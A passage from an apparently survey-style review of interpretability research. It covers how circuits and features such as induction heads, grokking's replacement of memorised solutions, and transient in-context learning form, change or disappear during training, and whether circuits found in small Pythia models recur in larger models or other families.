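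The heads also started to change before they passed the test. Xu measured how many directions a head's output spread across when the input varied. For Pythia's strongest induction head, this number rose from about 3 to 27 between 0.13 and 0.54 billion tokens. At a billion tokens, the head still attended to the correct position only about four times as strongly as to an average one. By 6.3 billion tokens, it attended to the correct position 172 times as strongly. Like the parity networks of Barak and colleagues, the head changed internally well before it was useful.

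### Following features through training

Researchers can track features as well as attention heads through training, using a crosscoder. This is a separate network that learns a single list of features to describe the internal states of several checkpoints. It also learns how strongly each checkpoint represents each feature, so researchers can see when a feature appears and whether it lasts.

In *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025) trained crosscoders on one middle layer from each of two Pythia models, with 160 million and 6.9 billion weights, across 32 checkpoints. Some features were already present in the random starting weights and gradually faded. Most of the others began to form around step 1,000, or 2 billion tokens, when the models had finished learning the frequencies of words and word pairs.

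In the larger model, features that respond to the previous token appeared between steps 1,000 and 5,000. Features for induction and for the wider context mostly appeared between steps 10,000 and 100,000. Step 10,000 is about 21 billion tokens into training, well after the first induction heads appeared in Pythia 1B. The difference in model size might account for some of the gap. Another possible reason is that heads learn to copy before the middle layer develops separate features for the different kinds of repeated text.

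Features for a single skill also appeared in a sensible order. To choose the verb in "The teachers near the desk are", a model has to detect that "teachers" is plural and that "near the desk" interrupts the sentence. In the smaller Pythia model, features for plural nouns appeared before features that mark the end of the interrupting phrase.

To test whether complex features generally come later, Ge and colleagues had a language model rate 100 features from 1 (simple) to 5 (complex), based on the text that activated each one most. Features rated more complex tended to reach their greatest strength later, but the correlation was .31, so the ratings accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in timing.

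The result on retention was stronger. Most features, once formed, were present in more than 60% of the checkpoints. That is close to the maximum for a feature that formed at step 1,000, because only 21 of the 32 checkpoints (66%) came from that step or later. However, a crosscoder probably misses some short-lived features, because it can learn only a limited number and can reduce its error most by learning those that many checkpoints share.

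The features also changed direction within the model's internal state, sharply around step 1,000 and slowly after that. Researchers might therefore have to locate a feature again at later checkpoints, as with the components of a circuit.

Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2026), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, asked which features matter for making verbs agree with their subjects. They compared three checkpoints at a time and estimated how much a model's preference for the correct verb depended on each feature. After 1 billion tokens of training, Pythia 1B relied on features for particular words, such as "man", and word fragments, such as "-ans". By 4 billion tokens it was using more general features, including one for plural nouns that refer to people, and its accuracy had risen from near chance to more than 90%. Accuracy hardly changed afterwards, but new features, such as one for nouns formed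 from verbs, continued to gain importance.

A similar change occurred in BLOOM, a multilingual model. Early in training, many of its features worked in only one language, apart from those for punctuation. By the end, languages written in the Latin alphabet shared many more of the features that mattered for agreement, while Arabic and Hindi shared fewer.

The fragment detectors' decline in importance is compatible with the finding that most features persist, because a feature can remain in a model while one particular skill comes to depend on it less. Bayazit and colleagues also labelled only the most important features, and did so by hand. The sequence they found runs from specific to general, which is different from small to large, since a general feature for plural nouns might need no more neurons than the collection of narrow detectors the model relied on before.

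In *The Birth of Knowledge*, Sawmya, Adler and Shavit (2025) studied features for academic subjects in the 12-billion-weight Pythia model. Fewer than 3% were active in the first 1,000 training steps. The share then rose, fell by 32 percentage points between steps 20,000 and 30,000, and rose again by 56 points by step 40,000. Features for physics, mathematics and law became active earlier than those for history, biology and chemistry.

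These dates are hard to interpret because Sawmya and colleagues identified the features only at the final checkpoint, then looked for the same directions in earlier ones. Since the directions of features change during training, the model could have represented a subject earlier in a different direction. The sudden jump might show when the model's internal states came to resemble their final form rather than when it learned the subjects.

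### Changing the order of the data

The mixture of data stays roughly the same throughout ordinary pretraining, so the order in which skills appear does not come from the order of the texts. Sorting the texts could still change which skills appear first. In *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining: An Analysis of Learning Dynamics*, Elgaar and Amiri (2026) trained Pythia models on the same 300 billion tokens in four orders. One was the usual random order, and the others sorted the texts by the age at which people typically learn their words, by word frequency and by the variety of their verbs. They tested all four orders on models with 14 to 410 million weights, but only two orders on a model with a billion weights.

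Each training run of the 14-million-weight models was divided into phases using 14 measurements of the weights. With every order, the models went through the same sequence of phases but spent different amounts of time in each. This suggests that the general course of training is hard to rearrange. However, the phases describe statistics of the weights, so the models could have learned particular skills in a different sequence while still going through the same phases.

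The order of the data did affect some skills at the end of training. Starting with text with little variety in its verbs improved accuracy on one type of question by about 9 percentage points on average, though not in the 410-million-weight model. Reversing that order removed much of its general advantage in accuracy. Sorting by word frequency reduced accuracy on one type of quantifier by about 14 points. Elgaar and Amiri note that sorting also changed when the models saw each source of text. For instance, the frequency order put more code near the beginning and more web pages near the end. The effects may therefore have come from the sources as much as from the words.

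What a model learns before it sees any language can also matter. Cheng, Aletras and Valentino (2026), in *Logic Before Language*, first trained a model with 254 million weights on about 2.5 billion tokens of formal logical proofs. They then replaced its embeddings and output matrix with random ones and trained it on 100 billion tokens of ordinary text. They tested it on 17 of the simple tasks from the Implicit Curriculum study, keeping only those that at least one of their models could learn.

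The model trained on logic first reached an average accuracy of 80% with 36 billion fewer tokens of text than a model without this preparation. At the end of training it scored 87.4%, compared with 77.3% for the other model. Its advantage was clearest on changes of word form, reading comprehension and tasks that combine several steps. Yet the two models were almost equally good at predicting ordinary text, so models with nearly the same loss can still differ considerably in when they acquire particular skills. Cheng and colleagues also found that the two models' internal states still differed noticeably in the middle layers after 100 billion tokens.

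### Timing compared with circuit size

Most of these studies record when a model learns a task or a type of feature, which does not show how many units the model uses. Even a composite task may not need a larger circuit. Turning "run" into "RUNNING" takes more components than turning it into "running" if the model performs the two steps in sequence, but the model might go straight to the answer. Emmy Liu and colleagues cite earlier work by Khandelwal and Pavlick that found models doing both.

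Xu's study allows a rough comparison of circuit size because it counts heads. Besides induction heads, Xu tracked attention sinks, which are heads that attend mostly to the first token, whatever that token is. An attention sink is a single head, while an induction circuit needs at least two. If small circuits form first, attention sinks should appear before induction circuits.

In two of the three models, sinks became common much later than induction heads. OLMo had its induction heads by 23 billion tokens, but only 7% of its heads were sinks at 117 billion. That share rose to 70% by the next checkpoint, at 264 billion. In OLMoE, sinks did not make up half of the heads until 419 billion tokens, about 20 times as many tokens as its induction heads took to appear. In Pythia, both kinds of head first appeared at the same checkpoint, so Xu could not tell which came first.

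This counterexample has limits. OLMoE already had a few sinks at its first public checkpoint, so the delay there was in sinks becoming widespread, not in the first one forming. A head that always attends to the same position may also do too little to count as a circuit. Xu never found a sink in the first two layers of any model and suggests that a sink becomes useful only after earlier layers have combined information from several tokens. If so, sinks would spread late because they depend on those earlier layers, even though each one is as small as an attention circuit can be.

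## Early mechanisms that are later replaced or rebuilt

An early circuit helps explain a finished model only if the model still uses it. The best-studied case where a model stops using an early circuit is grokking, in which a network fits its training examples long before it can answer new ones correctly. Alethea Power and colleagues discovered the effect in small transformers trained on arithmetic, and other researchers have since traced what happens inside the network.

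### From memorised sums to a general algorithm

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers modulo 113, which means giving the remainder after dividing their sum by 113. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. The network soon answered all of these correctly but did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training pairs, its accuracy on the other pairs rose to nearly 100%.

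The finished network adds by rotating around a circle. At frequency *k*, it represents the number *a* by the angle 2π*ka*/113. Its score for a candidate answer *c* is roughly a sum of terms cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/113), one for each of the five frequencies it uses (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). With equal weights, the total is 5 when *c* is correct, because every cosine equals 1, and about −2 when *c* is off by one. Deleting any of the five frequencies from the output raised the loss considerably, and deleting everything except those five lowered it by 70%.

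Nanda and colleagues then removed these five frequencies at earlier checkpoints and measured how well the network did on the training pairs. Until epoch 1,400 (an epoch is one pass through the training data), the network improved without them because it was memorising. Between epochs 1,400 and 9,400, it depended on them more and more but still failed on new pairs. From epoch 9,400 to epoch 14,000, weight decay, which shrinks every weight a little at each step, removed the memorised solution. Accuracy on new pairs did not jump until then.

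*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, describes grokking as the setting where researchers have demonstrated such progress measures most completely. It also notes that they typically derive the measures from the finished mechanism and then apply them to earlier checkpoints. The measures therefore track the growth of the final circuit well but reveal little about how the memorised solution worked.

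The replacement happened only under certain conditions. The networks did not grok without weight decay or some other form of regularisation, which favours simpler solutions. When trained on at least 60% of the pairs, they learned the general algorithm straight away. A network learning to add five-digit numbers grokked when trained repeatedly on the same 700 examples, but not when given new ones at every step. Language models are trained on most of their text only once or a few times, so this kind of replacement may be less common in them.

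### Why the general circuit wins

A network that already answers every training example correctly can still lower its loss by giving the correct answers higher scores. This usually requires larger weights, which weight decay penalises. In *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) argue that training therefore eventually favours efficient circuits. They measure efficiency by the score a circuit produces for a given weight norm, rather than by how much it reduces the loss relative to its complexity.

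Suppose a general circuit needs a norm of 5 to produce a certain score and a memorising circuit needs a norm of 8. The penalty grows with the square of the norm, so it is about 2.6 times as large for the memorising circuit. Training can reduce the total penalty by strengthening the general circuit and weakening the memorising one, without changing the network's answers on the training data. The network groks, generalising only after a delay, if it also learns the memorising circuit faster. In a simplified simulation, the delay vanished when both circuits were learned equally fast, and the network never generalised when the general circuit was the less efficient one.

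A memorising circuit has to store every additional training example, so the norm it needs grows with the amount of data, while the norm of a general circuit does not. Varma and colleagues confirmed both predictions in networks that had only one kind of circuit. The two kinds of circuit should therefore be equally efficient at some critical amount of data.

To test this, they took networks that had learned modular addition perfectly and continued training them on a small part of the same data. Below a critical number of examples, accuracy on the other pairs fell to nearly zero, which they call ungrokking. The strength of the weight decay did not affect that critical number. The networks lost the general algorithm even though none of the remaining examples contradicted it. In 200 further runs with slightly more data than the critical amount, at least six ended with partial accuracy on new pairs,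 as expected if the two circuits were evenly matched.

Other researchers have seen grokking without weight decay, so weight decay does not fully explain it. Varma and colleagues suspect that gradient descent has a similar bias. They also expect a less clear pattern in language models, where many circuits contribute to each prediction and vary widely in efficiency and in how fast they are learned.

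### Whether the larger solution came first

Networks that grok learn a larger, memorised solution before a smaller, general one, if size is measured by weight norm. In the network that Nanda and colleagues studied, the sum of the squared weights fell gradually as the general circuit formed, then sharply as the memorised solution disappeared.

The comparison is less clear when size is measured in units. In the finished network, 433 of the 512 neurons worked mostly at a single frequency, so the general algorithm took up most of the layer, but it is unclear how many neurons the memorised answers had needed. Sparse parity allows a better comparison. Varma and colleagues cite work by Merrill and colleagues in which a sparse subnetwork produced the general answers, grew as the network grokked, and took over from a denser solution.

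A defender of the order claim could reply that memorising is simpler to reach step by step, because each memorised sum lowers the loss on one example by itself. The rotation algorithm requires the network to encode the numbers, combine them and read off the answer at matching frequencies, and each part helps little without the others. Nanda and colleagues offer a similar explanation, which they label as speculation. This explanation also fits the results on parity tasks, where networks first learned what they could learn in pieces that were each useful on their own.

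If each memorised sum counts as a tiny circuit, the network does learn small circuits before large ones. But it later discards thousands of those early circuits, which contradicts the claim that networks keep the circuits they learn first.

### Fast and slow patterns

Davies, Langosco and Krueger (2023), in *Unifying Grokking and Double Descent*, connect grokking with double descent, in which accuracy on new data improves, gets worse and then improves again. They model training as a mixture of three kinds of pattern. The network quickly learns heuristics that work on new data, then somewhat later memorises in ways that don't, and finally learns general patterns that eventually dominate. In this model, training shows double descent if the heuristics are strong and the long delay of grokking if they are weak.

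In this model, the network gets a training example right if at least one pattern does. If one pattern succeeds on 80% of the examples and another succeeds independently on 50%, the network gets 90% right. Training accuracy can therefore stay steady while the pattern that accounts for most of the correct answers changes.

A network trained on modular division learned early that zero divided by anything is zero, which briefly raised its accuracy on new examples. Memorisation then pushed its accuracy below chance on new examples where the number being divided wasn't zero. Davies and colleagues also trained networks of different widths for the same number of steps. As width increased, the loss on new examples fell, rose around the point where the network could fit its training data, and fell again. After training, a small network might therefore rely on memorised answers for a task that a larger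 one solves with a general rule.

However, Davies and colleagues built the eventual preference for general patterns into their model as an assumption, so the model describes when the change happens but does not explain why.

### The disagreement between Pope and Shah

Researchers were debating that preference before anyone published the rotation algorithm. In the forum post *Hypothesis*, Quintin Pope (2022) argued that gradient descent favours general circuits because they receive more reinforcement. Each example that a circuit answers correctly strengthens it, so a circuit that memorises one example is strengthened only by that example, while the updates for all the others gradually degrade it. Pope expected shallow circuits to merge over several rounds into increasingly general ones.

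Rohin Shah, later a co-author of the circuit-efficiency paper, had proposed a different explanation. A memorising function is complicated, so training might get it only to 95% confidence. The weights would then drift until they reached the simpler general function, and the network would quickly become confident. In reply to Pope, Shah agreed that merging probably describes most neural networks, and suggested that grokking is a special case where there is nothing useful between memorising and the true rule.

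Shah suggested testing whether the network had already found the general function when grokking began. If it had, a learning rate 100 times higher should make the rest of the process 100 times faster. Tom Lieberum tried this on modular addition. A hundredfold increase ruined accuracy, but a tenfold increase shortened the grokking stage from about 1,700 steps to 150. Shah at first considered this fairly strong support for his account.

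Later runs went against Shah's explanation. When Pope raised the learning rate tenfold, the network lost much of its accuracy on the training data and never fully generalised. Lieberum found that no increase in the learning rate helped on a harder task involving permutations. Shah concluded that one could not simply raise the learning rate once grokking had started, and called this "a hit to my story".

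The measurements by Nanda and colleagues are also evidence against a long random drift, because the general circuit grew steadily for thousands of epochs before accuracy jumped. They do not show whether shallow circuits merged, as Pope expected. The circuit-efficiency account includes Shah's idea that the general solution reaches high confidence more efficiently, with weight decay as the main cause. Pope's conclusion that training favors general circuits seems right for these tasks, but ungrokking shows that this effect depends on having enough data.

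### In-context learning that appears and fades

Some transformers go the opposite way, from a general method to memorised answers. The general method is in-context learning, which means using information in the input to solve a task without changing the weights.

In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained 12-layer transformers to label a handwritten character after seeing eight others with their labels. Three of the eight were from the same class as the character to be labelled, so the network could copy their label. It could also memorise the label of each class, because these stayed the same throughout training. To find out which it did, they tested it on sequences in which each class was randomly relabelled 0 or 1, so only copying from the context would work.

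Accuracy on this test rose and then slowly fell, while the training loss kept improving. An earlier study with the same settings missed the decline because it stopped after 500,000 steps. Making the network deeper did not prevent the decline, but wider networks and more classes slowed it. A moderate penalty on large weights seemed to stop it, which suggests that in-context learning had the smaller weight norm. Singh, Chan and colleagues describe the change as, in a sense, the opposite of grokking.

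In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) examined a smaller transformer with two layers of eight attention heads. Its final strategy combined memory and copying. The network had memorised the label for each class, but it could output that label only by copying it from somewhere in the context.

At first, the network used an induction circuit to find the label next to the matching character. As the strategy changed, the first-layer heads stopped attending to the preceding token and began attending to the current one, while the second-layer heads hardly changed. In any checkpoint after the induction circuit had formed, substituting the second layer from the end of training had almost no effect on the network's behaviour.

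The IOI circuit kept the same algorithm even as its individual components changed. Here, the network switched to a different algorithm but reused some of the same components. A circuit diagram made early in training would still include important second-layer heads, but it would misdescribe how the network later uses them.

In-context learning, the temporary strategy, also depended on the hybrid strategy that replaced it. When only in-context learning could solve the task, networks had difficulty learning it, but they learned it quickly if Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues gave them the second layer of a network that had already settled on the hybrid strategy. Second layers from a network for which in-context learning had never been useful also helped, provided they came from a limited period in the middle of its training. In-context learning seems to have appeared because it was close to the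 path towards the hybrid strategy.

A small mathematical model reproduces this pattern. In-context learning and the hybrid strategy each have three parts, two of which they share. The remaining parts compete because the loss includes a term that is large when both are present. The part specific to the hybrid takes longer to learn but allows a slightly lower final loss. In simulations, the part specific to in-context learning grew quickly and then shrank to zero. When the hybrid had no final loss advantage, in-context learning persisted because it was learned faster.

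This suggested changing the training data so that the context included the exact image the network had to label, instead of another example from its class. In-context learning then persisted, and in 12-layer models it lasted for as long as the researchers trained them.

Other studies also relate the switch to the data. *Toward Understanding In-context vs. In-weight Learning* (Chan, Chen and colleagues, 2024) offers a theory in which using context is at first more accurate for rare classes than relying on memory, and in-context learning can fade as memory improves. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) reports that transformers trained on few different tasks memorised them immediately, while those trained on many often continued to generalise. Transformers trained on a moderate number of tasks approached the general solution and then moved away from it.

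The effect of penalising large weights is less clear. In the minimal model of *Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization* (2024), in-context learning fades only if the penalty applies to the attention head. Singh, Chan and colleagues saw it fade without any penalty, and penalising only the attention layers did not preserve it. They did not test large language models, but they suggest that language may delay the fading because it has many words, which occur at very different frequencies.

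### Heads that take on another function

Individual heads in language models show a related change. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) studied 12 models with between 70 million and 7 billion weights. When a prompt contains examples such as "hot, cold" and "big, small", some heads, called function vector heads, produce a compact representation of the task, which here is to give the opposite. To find these heads, they gave the models prompts with the answers shuffled, replaced one head's output with its average output on correct prompts, and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose.

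Many function vector heads began as induction heads. Their induction scores were high early in training and fell as they started to represent tasks. No head changed in the opposite direction. In most of the fully trained models, the function vector heads still scored higher for induction than at least 90% of all heads.

Removing function vector heads greatly reduced the models' ability to learn a task from examples. In models with more than a billion weights, removing induction heads harmed this ability no more than removing random heads, as long as the main function vector heads stayed in place. Induction heads still mattered more than function vector heads for improving the prediction of words late in a long text, which is the benefit Olsson and colleagues had measured.

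Yin and Steinhardt speculate that induction makes it easier for a model to learn the more complex function. If so, some early induction heads would be a temporary step toward learning that function, even though other heads continue to perform induction. That fits Xu's finding that the number of induction heads stayed roughly constant while some of the heads changed.

### Stages in which complexity falls

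The loss does not show whether a network is adding structure or simplifying what it has, but the local learning coefficient gives some indication. Suppose a network has one weight, *w*, and its loss is *w*². If we tolerate a loss of 0.01, *w* can be anywhere from −0.1 to 0.1. If we tolerate only 0.0001, the range is ten times narrower. The width of the range is proportional to the tolerance raised to the power ½, and this exponent is the coefficient.

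With two weights and a loss of *w*₁² + *w*₂², the permitted area is proportional to the tolerance, so the coefficient is 1. If the second weight stops affecting the loss, the coefficient drops back to ½. A network can therefore become simpler in this sense when it stops using some of its weights, even if it still contains them.

Hoogland, Wang and colleagues estimated the coefficient throughout training in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers*. In their small language model, it rose as the model learned bigrams and then common short phrases. It fell slightly in the third stage, when heads that attend to the preceding token formed, and rose again as the model completed its induction circuit.

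They also trained transformers to infer a linear rule from example points in the input. The coefficient rose while the models learned to do this, then fell during two later stages, in which some of the weights that rescale the models' internal signals shrank to almost zero. The loss continued to fall. Training therefore simplified part of what the models had learned, but the coefficient is a single total for the whole network, so it cannot identify which mechanism changed. The total could also rise while a smaller mechanism was being removed.

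The coefficient may also help explain why general solutions fade. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) studies the same kind of task with a moderate number of rules in the training data. The transformers first used a method that works for any linear rule, then specialised in the rules they had seen. The paper attributes the change to a trade-off between loss and complexity that shifts during training.

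The quantity *nL* + λ log *n* from singular learning theory shows how this could work. Suppose the general solution has a coefficient λ of 50 and a loss *L* of 0.10, while the specialised one has a coefficient of 100 and a loss of 0.09. The general solution has the lower, and so better, value until the number of examples *n* reaches about 54,500, and then the specialised solution does. The general solution is simpler in the sense that its coefficient is lower, so the simpler solution comes first, as the order claim predicts, but the network does not keep it.

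### When more data makes a learner drop a shortcut

In the compression theory of Marty and colleagues, a learner switches from a shortcut to a more complex rule when the number of examples exceeds the extra bits needed to describe the rule divided by the bits it saves on each example. If the rule takes 900 more bits to describe than the shortcut and saves 0.6 bits per example, the switch comes at 1,500 examples. The learner drops a less reliable shortcut sooner.

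A third rule can also replace the better one. Suppose it takes another 9,000 bits to describe and saves a further 0.1 bits per example. It takes over at 90,000 examples, even if it depends on some peculiarity of the training data and fails on other data. As the amount of data grows, the learner first drops a bad shortcut for the better rule, then drops that rule for a more complicated shortcut.

Marty and colleagues found two switches in what networks relied on as training data increased. The networks sorted handwritten digits into low and high ones, and the colour of the digit was an easy but unreliable clue. With more data, they stopped relying on colour and used the digit's shape. In another version, a small pattern at the edge of each image predicted the answer well, but using it required the network to memorise many patterns. Given enough data, the networks came to rely on these patterns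 more than on the shape. The predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976, although the theory predicts a sudden switch and the networks changed gradually.

Marty and colleagues provide only indirect evidence about whether networks keep early mechanisms. They trained a separate network for each amount of data, so a network that ended up using shape might never have relied on colour. They also estimated a rule's complexity from how much data a network needs to learn it, so a rule that counts as simple might still use many units.

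### What becomes of early mechanisms

| Outcome | Examples | How far an early explanation would still hold |
|---|---|---|
| Kept | The direction that encodes word frequencies; most of the features that Ge and colleagues tracked in Pythia | It describes a mechanism the model still has, though researchers may have to locate it again |
| Reused in a new role | The second-layer heads studied by Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues; the induction heads that Yin and Steinhardt saw become function vector heads | It identifies important heads but not their current function |
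| Left unused | Neurons that respond to only one output class | It describes something that is still there but does not help the model |
| Removed | Memorised sums after grokking; the general algorithm after ungrokking; in-context learning that fades | It describes a method the network no longer uses |

It is unclear whether the early bigram mechanism in Pythia survived unchanged or later circuits replaced it using the same weights.

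The clear cases of removal come from small networks that had two complete ways to solve one task, usually trained repeatedly on a limited set of examples. In language models, the best-documented change is that attention heads take on new functions. Language models may seldom learn a complete substitute for an early mechanism, or researchers may have studied too few early mechanisms to see one replaced. Finding out would require following the components of many early circuits to the end of training and testing both what they compute and whether the model still depends on them.

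## Whether circuits found in small models reappear in larger ones

To test whether a small model's circuit reappears in a larger one, researchers must map the circuit for the same task in both models and compare the two. The fullest attempt is *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024), in which Tigges and colleagues mapped circuits for four tasks in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters.

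### Four tasks in the Pythia models

Tigges and colleagues chose four tasks that small models can do. The first was indirect object identification (IOI). In the pronoun task, a model has to continue a sentence about Paul with "he" rather than "she". In the greater-than task, it has to complete "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a number above 32. In the fourth task, it has to make a verb agree with its subject, as in "The keys on the cabinet are". They used 70 sentences each for IOI and the pronoun task, and 200 each for the other two.

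To find a circuit, they paired each sentence with a corrupted version that had a different answer. For "John and Mary went to the shop; John gave a drink to", the corrupted version has Mary giving the drink. They then used gradients to estimate how much the model's answer would worsen if each connection, on its own, carried the signal from the corrupted sentence. They ranked the connections and kept the smallest top-ranked set that preserved 80% of the model's performance while all other connections carried corrupted signals. For example, if the full model scores "Mary" 4 points above "John", the circuit alone must produce a lead of at least 3.2.

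The parts of these circuits were attention heads and whole layers of neurons, so the method could not detect differences between individual neurons.

For IOI, Tigges and colleagues also worked out what the heads do. They used path patching, which changes one head's output and lets the change reach the answer only through chosen later heads. First, induction heads and duplicate-token heads detect that "John" has occurred twice. S-inhibition heads (S stands for "subject") then use this to steer later heads away from "John". Finally, name-mover heads attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output, while copy-suppression heads lower the score of the repeated name.

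They next calculated how much of the effect at each step came from these types of head. In every model from 160 million to 2.8 billion weights, the share was above 70% for the last step and generally above 50% for the others. (The 70-million-weight model never learned the task.) The same algorithm therefore recurred across about an 18-fold range of model sizes, although the 160-million-weight model did not use duplicate-token heads and others did.

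This is good evidence that the circuit carries over to larger models on one simple task. But at a share of 50%, heads that the study did not classify account for half of the effect, so a larger model could use an additional mechanism and still pass the test. The models also had little room to differ on these tasks, since all but the smallest reached about the same final performance. Tigges and colleagues thought it very possible that harder tasks, which allow more kinds of solution, would show different trends.

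Pythia models with 410 million to 2.8 billion weights learned IOI fastest, while the two largest, with 6.9 and 12 billion, learned it about as slowly as the 160-million-weight model. Tigges and colleagues did not map circuits in the two largest models because of the computing required, so their study does not show whether those models used the same algorithm as the smaller ones.

### Heads that change while the algorithm stays

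The heads in these circuits were much less stable than the algorithm. In the 160-million-weight model, one head in layer 4 became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped being one after 30 billion. The same model's main successor head, which turns "Thursday" into "Friday", lost this function towards the end of training, just as a head in the last layer gained it. The model's performance hardly changed in either case. In larger models, the heads that made up each circuit tended to change less, but the pronoun circuit changed considerably even late in training.

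The timing was similar across model sizes. Induction heads formed soon after 2 billion training tokens in most models, and name movers formed between 2 and 8 billion. Of the five kinds of match Trott lists, the IOI circuits agreed in function, timing and how their parts relate to one another, but not in position. Tigges and colleagues did not test the fifth, whether the heads occupied the same region of weight space.

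Trott argues that the field has no principled way to predict which other models will contain a circuit found in GPT-2. Each trained network is one of a vast number of possible networks, and its architecture, starting weights and training data all influence its mechanisms. Researchers seldom specify which population of models the network they study is supposed to represent.

Trott's own demonstration used 36 Pythia models, about the narrowest population available, with nine random seeds at each of four sizes from 14 to 410 million weights. Trott measured 1-back attention, the share of a head's attention that goes to the preceding token, on ten English stories. The training step alone accounted for 95% of the variation in the strength of each model's strongest 1-back head. On average, the growth curves correlated at .99 between seeds of the same size and at .95 between models of different sizes.

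The differences between sizes were small but systematic. In larger models, 1-back attention started to grow slightly earlier, grew more steeply and peaked higher. Someone who studied only the 14-million-weight model would have predicted the timing in larger models quite well but underestimated how specialised their heads become.

Trott presents this as a lower bound, since findings that did not generalise across such similar models would be unlikely to generalise anywhere. According to Trott, the mechanisms most likely to recur are those closely tied to tokens and next-token prediction, such as induction heads. Tasks that researchers define in human terms are a riskier choice, and IOI is arguably one of them, because no model is trained on IOI as such.

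### Why circuits that grow are not simply contained

Tigges and colleagues also found that larger models used larger circuits. The correlation between model size and the number of components in the circuit, averaged over checkpoints, was .9 for the greater-than task, .72 for both IOI and verb agreement, and .6 for pronouns. Each correlation is based on at most six model sizes. With six, a correlation of .6 or stronger, in either direction, would arise by chance about one time in five, so only the greater-than result is convincing by itself, although all four correlations are positive.

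A larger model can implement a small model's algorithm with a different circuit, reportedly because several of its heads take on the same role. Suppose a small model has one name mover head and a large one has four. The models were trained separately and the large one divides the work among its four heads, so none of them is a direct counterpart of the small model's head.

The split units in the embedding theorem are an exact case of this, because splitting adds units without changing the algorithm. Real models are unlikely to contain exact copies, but the example shows that a circuit can grow and still carry over in the weak sense, which requires only that the steps match.

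A circuit's growth with model size matters most to someone who wants to intervene on it. Switching off one name mover head might disable indirect object identification (IOI) in a small model but have little effect in a large one, where other heads also copy the name to the output.

The growth of circuits in larger models also complicates the claim that small circuits form before large ones. If the IOI algorithm takes more heads in one model than in another, the IOI circuit has no single size. Tigges and colleagues saw circuit sizes fluctuate even within one training run, with no clear pattern. Any test of the claim therefore has to compare circuits within the same model, preferably at the same checkpoint.

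### Three models of similar size

Pythia models share an architecture, a training recipe and a data set, so comparing them cannot show whether circuits carry over to a different family. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (Xu, 2026) compares three models of roughly the same size from different families: Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE. Xu also used these models to study when induction heads form. OLMoE is a mixture of experts, meaning that each token passes through only 8 of the 64 groups of neurons in a layer.

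Xu selected heads by where they attend, replaced their outputs with an average, and counted how often the model's top prediction was still correct. The table gives the results for 500 IOI prompts, with changes in percentage points.

| Heads removed | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (accuracy) | 90% | 88% | 59% |
| Previous-token heads | −82 | +6 | +26 |
| Induction heads | −1 | −3 | −1 |
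| Name movers | +7 | −17 | −18 |
| S-inhibition heads | −33 | −32 | +1 |

All three models have previous-token heads, which formed within the first 2% of training. Removing them almost eliminated Pythia's ability to do indirect object identification (IOI) but improved the other two models' performance on it. A component can therefore recur in every model without having the same role in each.

The Pythia column seems to conflict with Tigges and colleagues' finding that name movers and copy-suppression heads produced most of the direct effect on the answer. Different definitions of a name mover may explain part of the conflict. Xu counted a head as a name mover if it attended to the right name, whereas Tigges and colleagues also required that it copy the name and that removing it harm the answer. Some of Xu's name movers may attend to "Mary" without raising the score for "Mary".

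Other heads may also compensate when the name movers are missing. Removing the name movers alone had appeared to help Pythia. Removing the S-inhibition heads alone cut its accuracy to about 57%, and removing the name movers as well cut it by about 20 more points, to 38%, and made the model score the wrong name above the correct one.

Attention patterns were an even worse guide in a task where the model reads where two people live, each in a different city, and then has to say where one of them lives. Xu picked the five Pythia heads whose attention best fitted this task, but removing them raised accuracy from 49% to 86%. Four of the five were mainly attention sinks, and they had apparently been interfering with the computation.

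Xu tested four tasks in each of three models and concludes that no two of the 12 task-model combinations have the same main type of head with a comparable effect. This conclusion depends on what counts as comparable. In the task about cities, removing previous-token heads lowered performance by 32 points in OLMo and 38 in OLMoE, which looks fairly similar.

Each model also had only one training run. In an earlier experiment on a model with 51 million weights, Xu found that which heads became induction heads differed between six random seeds. A second training run of Pythia 1B might not depend on previous-token heads for IOI either, in which case some of the differences between families would be differences between runs.

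### Attention design against model size

*Architecture, Not Scale* (Venkatesh, 2026) compares three Pythia models with three Qwen2.5 models, varying both family and size. In Pythia, each attention head computes its own queries, keys and values, which roughly determine what the head looks for, what each token offers as a match, and what the head copies. Qwen2.5 saves memory by using grouped-query attention, in which several heads share one set of keys and values.

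Venkatesh removed attention heads one at a time, each time choosing the head whose removal did the most damage, and counted how many removals it took to cause 80% damage. The factual recall figures are based on questions that every model in the family could answer.

| Model | IOI | Induction | Factual recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | 5 | More than 20 | 135 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 2 | 22 | 50 |
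| Pythia 6.9B | 3 | 28 | 93 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1 | 6 | 1 |

Model family made more difference than model size. Venkatesh concludes that grouped-query attention concentrates circuits into a few heads, which would make many large modern models easier to interpret than people expect.

Venkatesh's counts for IOI in Pythia do not grow with model size, but the circuits that Tigges and colleagues mapped do. Both results may be right, because the studies measure different things. Tigges and colleagues counted the components a model needs to perform the task, while Venkatesh counted how many must be removed to break it. If a computation passes through ten heads in sequence, the model needs all ten, but removing any one of them breaks the computation.

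Another disagreement, about Pythia 160M, is harder to resolve. Venkatesh found no working induction circuit in the model, which did worse than chance at continuing repeated random tokens, but Tigges and colleagues found induction heads in it.

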